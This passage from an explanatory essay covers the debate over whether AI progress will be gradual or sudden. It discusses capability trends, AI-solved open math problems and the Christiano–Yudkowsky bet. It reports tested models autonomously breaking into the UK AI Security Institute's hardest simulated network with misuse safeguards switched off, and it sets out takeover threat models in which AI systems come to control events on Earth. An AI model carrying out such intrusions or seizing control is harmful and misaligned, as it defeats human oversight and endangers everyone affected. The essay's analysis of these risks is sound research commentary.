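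Their explanation doesn't cover every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models by prediction error instead of size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a particular level, even with smoother scoring. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that hadn't. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trains one model at each size would see a jump at whatever size a model first happened to learn the skill.

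All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that people could often have predicted an ability by using a finer measure, which is valuable, but someone who needs a correct total still gets it abruptly. As of 2026, researchers largely accept that the choice of score produced many of the early examples of sudden jumps, but they still disagree about how many remain when the score is chosen well.

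These abilities also appeared in families of models whose sizes were far apart. GPT-3 is thirteen times as large as the next largest version that OpenAI tested with it. A gap that large can make a smooth rise in ability look sudden, and it isn't evidence of a ten-year jump.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Broad measures avoid some of this trouble by averaging over many tasks. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete about half of such tasks. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached 50 minutes.

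Progress has been faster since about 2024. METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January and revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so part of the steeper slope came from the choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In October 2026 Tadepalli gave the doubling time as four to seven months.

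If the horizon doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months afterwards, it would double nine times between then and the end of 2026 instead of five. That would put it a little over two years ahead of the old trend, without any model being far better than the one before it.

METR's time horizon estimates are too imprecise to detect a modest jump. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, a gap equal to about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A model could be half a year ahead of the trend without this test detecting it.

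METR extended the test in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The gap Naam found between benchmark extrapolations and companies' internal data is even wider for the original AI 2027 scenario, whose time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those in the internal data.

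Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year since. Like the time horizon, the index began to rise faster without a visible jump. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

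No model has come near a ten-year jump on either measure, but progress is so fast that almost none could. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years. A jump of that size would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 360 working years. On the index, ten years at the recent pace is 150 points, and GPT-5 is only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released about 14 months earlier, in mid-2024. The absence of a "substantial" discontinuity is therefore weak reassurance, since a two-year jump would be very large at today's pace and still wouldn't qualify.

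Acceleration can also be as surprising as a jump. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimate for Anthropic as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Their group, which wrote AI 2027, already expected AI to speed up research, but even its most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect that AI will become able to replace a company's whole research staff during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

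### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Progress in mathematics is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI progress has been smooth. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

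The size of the jump in years depends on the earlier rate. At most 31 solutions in the 34 years to 2025 is fewer than one a year, so 32 solutions equal at least 35 years of progress. Another estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. About half of notable conjectures were still unproved after 100 years, and the rest had fallen at a steady proportional rate. On that pattern, the time needed to resolve 32 out of 100 is:

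years = 100 × log₂(100 ÷ 68) ≈ 56

| Earlier rate | Years of progress in 32 solutions |
|---|---|
| Record year (four solutions) | 8 |
| Average for 1992 to 2025 | At least 35 |
| AI Impacts' half-life of 100 years | 56 |

It would be strange to define the trend as matching the record every year, so a fair figure for the jump is between 35 and 56 years, minus the six months that passed. A ranking by mentions may miss old problems that people stopped discussing after someone solved them, which would make past progress look slower than it was. But the true average would have to be about three and a half times djbinder's figure for the jump to be less than ten years.

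A discontinuity also has to come from a single advance, and these solutions came from several models and more than one company. The Algorithmic Bridge lists some of the earlier ones. On 23 July, a researcher announced that a 30-year-old conjecture about routing flows through networks was false, and a week later another announced that a 153-year-old conjecture of James Clerk Maxwell was false too. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model, Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The six months resemble AlphaGo's two years, in that several steps close together added up to an enormous advance.

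One step in the series was much larger than the others. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release solves 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. The release covers 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list of the most important problems in mathematics, which language models ranked by comparing them in pairs.

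Resolving 90 of 500 problems would take about 29 years at AI Impacts' half-life. Some of the 90 may be special cases, and if only 63% are complete solutions, as in the release overall, the figure drops to about 17 years. Either way, one company's release equals more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure that mathematicians had worked to improve for centuries.

There are reasons to discount it. OpenAI published all the results together, so mathematicians saw in a day what its staff had presumably watched accumulate. The total also depends on how many problems the company tried. It gave the model about 4,000, and the model solved 9% of them, lower than the 45% success rate the company had announced earlier. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000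 and $4 million. Much of the suddenness therefore came from running a capable model on thousands of problems at once, which no group of mathematicians could have done.

But AI Impacts did not discount its historical cases for reasons like these. For example, it counted the first non-stop Atlantic flight even though aircraft had been improving steadily. By the same rules, the October release counts too. This meets the condition AI Impacts set in 2018, so by its own reasoning it should now expect more jumps than it did then.

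### A smooth ability and a bunched set of problems

The number of problems AI models solve can jump without a jump in their mathematical ability. Models progressed from school word problems to research, reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 along the way. This progress was fast, but each stage built on the one before.

Suppose AI's ability rises steadily, so that each problem has a date on which AI becomes good enough to solve it. If those dates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, AI will solve about 7% of the problems in the busiest six months. If the standard deviation is seven months, it will solve a third of them in that time. Famous open problems may well be bunched this closely, since people have already solved the easier ones.

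The results also don't seem to come from a single trick, such as searching for counterexamples, which computers might be good at and which can disprove a conjecture without much theory. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that progress can be continuous and still give little warning. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the important zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. In more than a century and a half, nobody had ruled out zeros in even a thin band of constant width along the strip's edges. OpenAI's October release ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. According to Leech and colleagues,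 the mathematician Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. The full proof came from a different company 45 days later.

A slightly weaker result came six weeks before the famous one, as Christiano's view predicts, but it was itself a shock. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had regarded such a theorem as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer, another contributor, was stunned to find that two of the solutions, to seemingly unrelated problems, used one of his favourite techniques.

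The practical effects have been much smaller. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications of the October results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find some eventually. A gradualist who cares mainly about economic impact can therefore regard the episode as a jump in an ability that has not yet produced economic returns.

### From a weak network to a strong one

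Cybersecurity has more immediate consequences, and scores there have risen just as abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built networks that were harder to break into. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no weaknesses planted by its designers.

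OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at that network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. That result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

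The institute expected its test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Geo News also reports that the pace caught the institute off guard, in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Nobody can convert the result into years of progress, because the April and December networks differ and there are no earlier results for the harder one. It is also an all-or-nothing score, a kind that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If an intrusion needs 40 steps in a row, a model that manages each step 90% of the time succeeds in fewer than 2% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in two-thirds, and at 99.9% in 96%. A fairly small gain in reliability could therefore take a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Partial scores for each step would show whether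 that happened here, though the complete intrusion is what matters to the owner of a real network.

### Can gradualists forecast what people care about?

Yudkowsky anticipated this pattern in 2021. He expected prediction error and computing budgets to stay on their trends, but thought the things people care about could still change abruptly. He complained that gradualists could always find some smooth curve afterwards and declare themselves right. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast the measures people care about too. He expected them to be fairly continuous and offered to bet on them, which led to the two men's wager on the Mathematical Olympiad.

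Christiano's reply holds for some measures. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were accurate, and the second was of a useful skill. But OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 abruptly did very well.

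Forecasts further ahead have been inaccurate, mostly because they were too low. In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a test of competition mathematics. The best model at the time answered about 7% of the questions correctly. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual figure was 50%. They missed even though they could see the trend and many people followed the test.

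Yudkowsky's side also has a weakness, because the claim that something people care about will change abruptly is hard to refute. He didn't say in 2021 that the change would come in open mathematical problems, and someone who searches a few hundred measures for a break will find one. People discuss Go, protein folding, mathematics and network attacks because the progress there was dramatic, so these cases can't show how often AI breaks its trends. A sudden gain in general ability ought to appear in the broad averages, which have started rising faster but haven't jumped.

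His description still fits 2026 better than Christiano's does. A gradualist who followed Epoch AI's index all year would have seen steady gains, but learned almost nothing from them about when AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis or break into the institute's hardest network. Predicting that requires knowing how difficulty is distributed within each field, and nobody has measured this in most fields, including AI research itself. If the remaining tasks in AI research are spread out in difficulty, steady improvement will automate them over several years. If they are as tightly bunched as famous mathematical problems seem to have been, a third of them could be automated in six months.

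## Who replied to the rebuttals, what did they predict, and who changed position?

Grace and Christiano published their rebuttals in February 2018. The best-known believers in a sudden takeoff gave no full answer for most of the time until November 2021, when Yudkowsky first argued at length that smooth trends can hide abrupt changes.

### A promise and a question

Yudkowsky first responded to Grace on Twitter. According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he was grateful to Grace for raising the level of the debate, but thought many steps in the argument needed more detail and hoped to write about them soon. He also couldn't tell whether Grace was using the history of technology as evidence about how research effort turns into progress, or just as a reason to demand a lot of proof from anyone who thought AI would be different.

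On 21 April 2019, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had written a rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts. Bensinger replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hadn't had time to write a thorough response, because its staff were trying to spend as little time as possible away from their main research. He didn't want other researchers to wait for them or to mistake their silence for agreement. Someone later asked under his comment whether the longer reply had appeared.

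One person linked to an older discussion, but someone who read it found mostly clarifications, disagreements about terms, and intuitions without supporting arguments. The reading group that had discussed Christiano's essay posted its notes. Another user set out several intuitions at length, including the thought experiment about copies of a 12-year-old and a 19-year-old, but had never tested them on anyone. They asked readers not to become more sceptical of a fast takeoff if the sketch was unconvincing.

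Bensinger gave an ordinary reason for the lack of a reply, so it was only weak evidence that no good reply existed. But one participant in the 2019 discussion who basically believed the arguments for a gradual takeoff had not fully accepted them, because many people still disagreed. Few of those people had published their reasons, so the participant was deferring mostly to arguments that nobody could check. A belief can last a long time in a small field when people defer to others who seem confident.

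The most careful reply before 2021 was Richard Ngo's essay on evolution and culture, and even Ngo shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### The conversations of 2021

Ngo also prompted the main exchange by asking Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed his objections into a chat as he read it. Christiano then joined him, and the two talked again on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The transcripts came out that November.

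They contained much of what Yudkowsky had promised in 2018, including his arguments about chimpanzees and feedback loops. They also showed that he didn't believe in the leap to 3,000% growth that Christiano had been arguing against. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Christiano changed his mind about one piece of evidence during the discussion. He had estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the previous trend, but he raised this to about ten years and agreed that it was "just a lot bigger than 5". The strongest version was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012, and he thought programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. That made 16 years of progress in five years, a lead of 11 years, which he reduced slightly to account for better hardware and inflated ratings.

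He still didn't accept that Go counted against him, because few people had worked on it before DeepMind did. He wanted Yudkowsky either to stop treating Go as a failed prediction of the gradualist view or to name something similar they could bet on.

Yudkowsky doubted that sensible investors would smooth the arrival of AI. Markets were falling that week over the debts of the Chinese property company Evergrande, and he had read about those debts several weeks earlier. If traders could react so late to public news, he saw no reason to trust businesses to invest in AI at the right time. The example shows that investors can be late, but an abrupt fall in prices is not much like the development of a technology that thousands of engineers have to build.

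### Why was it so hard to find a bet?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Christiano expected everything to grow at a steady rate, and that Yudkowsky expected the same until everyone suddenly died. The two predictions are identical until it is too late to settle a bet. Christiano similarly said during the talks that both men expected AI to resemble other technologies in the near future but disagreed about where that would lead.

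Yudkowsky named three things that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right:

- ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year;
- the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended;
- developers spending $10 trillion on training a single model.

But Christiano explained in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) that he didn't expect the first at all, and didn't expect the third until after people had faced the danger of losing control of AI. Each man misunderstood what the other's view implied.

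Only the economic prediction was left. Christiano offered a weaker version of it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving a 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four years at 10% would grow the economy by 46%, well short of doubling it. Yudkowsky still could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then he would have little use for the money. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying".

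They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a bold prediction too, but found none that would settle the matter in time. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's position as a forecast, but the position could still be true, because a theory about the last few months before superintelligence may predict little about earlier years.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on the question of whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The AI had to exist before the contest and be capable of gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

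The terms needed clarifying because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, several months later than a deadline of the 2025 contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, Christiano wrote that he had at first given less than 4% for the end-of-2025 deadline. He raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds.

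In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal score, and both systems scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Manifold market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

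Christiano did better on a related prediction. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests, and he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with some exceptions. Neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, and it needed up to three days for some of the problems it did solve.

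To score the main bet, Christiano counted "bits", where one bit doubles the odds that one forecaster deserves more trust than another:

credit in bits = log₂(winner's probability for what happened ÷ loser's probability for it)

Yudkowsky gave twice the probability that Christiano did to an AI winning gold, so he earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. The table applies the same rule to two other forecasts from early 2022.

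| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Bits earned against Christiano | Bits lost to Christiano if no AI had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Manifold market, after one trader bet it down from 58% | 40% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Yudkowsky won even though he expected to lose, and a commenter with "just an intuition" made a better forecast than both men. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. The result is stronger evidence that both men underestimated AI in mathematics than that one of them understood takeoff.

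Christiano had written down beforehand how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He gave gold an 8% chance overall. Combined with the change in his hard takeoff forecast, this implies that he thought gold had a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and a 6% chance if it wasn't. He considered a gold medal a sign that progress might depend more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily enlarging models.

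Christiano also explained why the bet was a poor test. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and the field had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. Under his theory, he expects smooth progress mainly in crowded, valuable fields, so a surprise in a small one is limited evidence against it. He suggested that a reader who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. When a commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, Christiano agreed that his suggestion was too strong, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

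### How far did readers move?

Several people who commented on Christiano's essay in 2018 said it had changed their minds. One had not noticed before reading it how little evolution selected chimpanzees for general intelligence, and moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff. A later reviewer said the essay had significantly shifted many people's opinions.

Another reader, by contrast, became less inclined to believe Christiano's view, because they already knew it and had expected a more convincing defence. Christiano took this well. He pointed out that if people know someone's conclusion in advance, the argument for it should disappoint them about half the time. Otherwise they could predict that it would persuade them, and should have changed their minds already.

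After the 2021 conversations, Rafael Harth surveyed readers on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agree with Yudkowsky). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the median moved from 5 to 7, but not how many people answered. Respondents were presumably willing to read long chat transcripts on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, so they don't represent AI researchers or even everyone interested in AI risk. Some movement towards Yudkowsky was also likely even if the two cases were equally good, because readers had been able to study Christiano's case for more than three years and were seeing Yudkowsky's full reply for the first time.

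The forecasting site Metaculus had a question based on Christiano's output test. In 2022, the chance its forecasters gave Christiano's side fell from about 73% to 69% after the debate. The debate may not have caused such a small change, and the forecasters had no record on comparable questions because nothing comparable had ever happened. Opinion moved in the same direction in both polls, but the polls differed on which man most people believed afterwards.

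Larger surveys have asked a related question. In 2022 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. These researchers were a much broader group than LessWrong readers, but they were judging the speed of progress rather than a jump in ability, and a gradualist could easily agree with the argument.

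### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

Christiano called his scenario "slow takeoff", and the name caused confusion from the start. A commenter in 2018 said that it suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt, but Christiano meant a transition of a few years. The reading group complained that his definition combined the speed of the change, its smoothness and whether it would happen in one place. Another LessWrong user warned newcomers that by "slow" Christiano meant something like an even faster takeoff without a sharp break.

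People were still trying to replace the term in 2024. In one discussion, some preferred "smooth" and "sharp". Others cared most about the time between the first AI able to transform the world and AI far more capable than any human, and suggested "long" and "short". Critics replied that people would confuse a long takeoff with long timelines, meaning a long wait before powerful AI arrives.

One participant showed how the transition from AI able to transform the world to superintelligence could be both smooth and short. The example assumes that simply enlarging models leads all the way to superintelligence, which takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and that AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, developers would get from one to the other in about ten months without any break in the trend.

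The same participant thought a smooth but short takeoff, with superintelligence before 2029, was fairly likely. In that case, they didn't expect world economic growth to reach even 25% a year before AI was far beyond human ability. That takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's output test, even though the participant agreed with him that progress would be smooth. By then, people who accepted much of the gradualist argument about trends could expect almost as little warning as people who had rejected it.

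### The main figures by late 2026

Christiano was never certain of a gradual takeoff. In the discussions after the 2021 talks, he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10% to 20% on the more extreme kind Yudkowsky expected. He had thought that a one-year doubling of output without an earlier four-year doubling would be more abrupt than anything in history. A commenter pointed out that, in one set of estimates, AI Impacts had found two equally abrupt accelerations around the time farming began. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong, though he doubted the estimates.

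By 2026 his forecasts had become much more urgent. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff but now seeing a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term".

In November he gave three lectures in Toronto in a series organised by Geoffrey Hinton, who also voiced alarm about AI safety (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

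A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In 2022 he had given only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and superintelligence is a more demanding standard.

The change is mainly about timing. Christiano's immediate worry is that AI will automate more and more of its own development and set off an intelligence explosion, and he had already accepted in 2018 that this process would lead to runaway growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the dates. When Christiano said there was little chance of a transition "that looks smooth", he was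 explaining why people would probably need to slow it down, not predicting a break in the trend of AI capability. However, his output test would be even harder to pass if superintelligence arrived by late 2027 than if it arrived by 2030, Patel's date.

Yudkowsky and Soares have moved less. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about what superintelligence would do, and its central claim could be true whether progress is gradual or sudden. They restated their expectation of a short takeoff in a separate essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI as general as a human is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, because human ability is not a natural ceiling. This is an argument about rapid progress after AGI rather than a jump to AGI. Its main example is again Go, where it says AI took about a year to go from never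 beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

In 2023 Hanson was still arguing that sudden takeoff required too many unlikely assumptions. But he had expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this made Hanson's position less relevant and left Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress. Grace's group revised its view most clearly in 2020, when its historical research showed that large discontinuities were more common than it had thought.

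By late 2026, the debate had largely moved on to speed and dates. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many people reconsidered their timelines after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people concerned with AI safety now expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world. None of these beliefs requires a discontinuity.

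Later that month, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed more than he expected. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Both thought that even a chance of about 20% was high enough for governments to need a plan.
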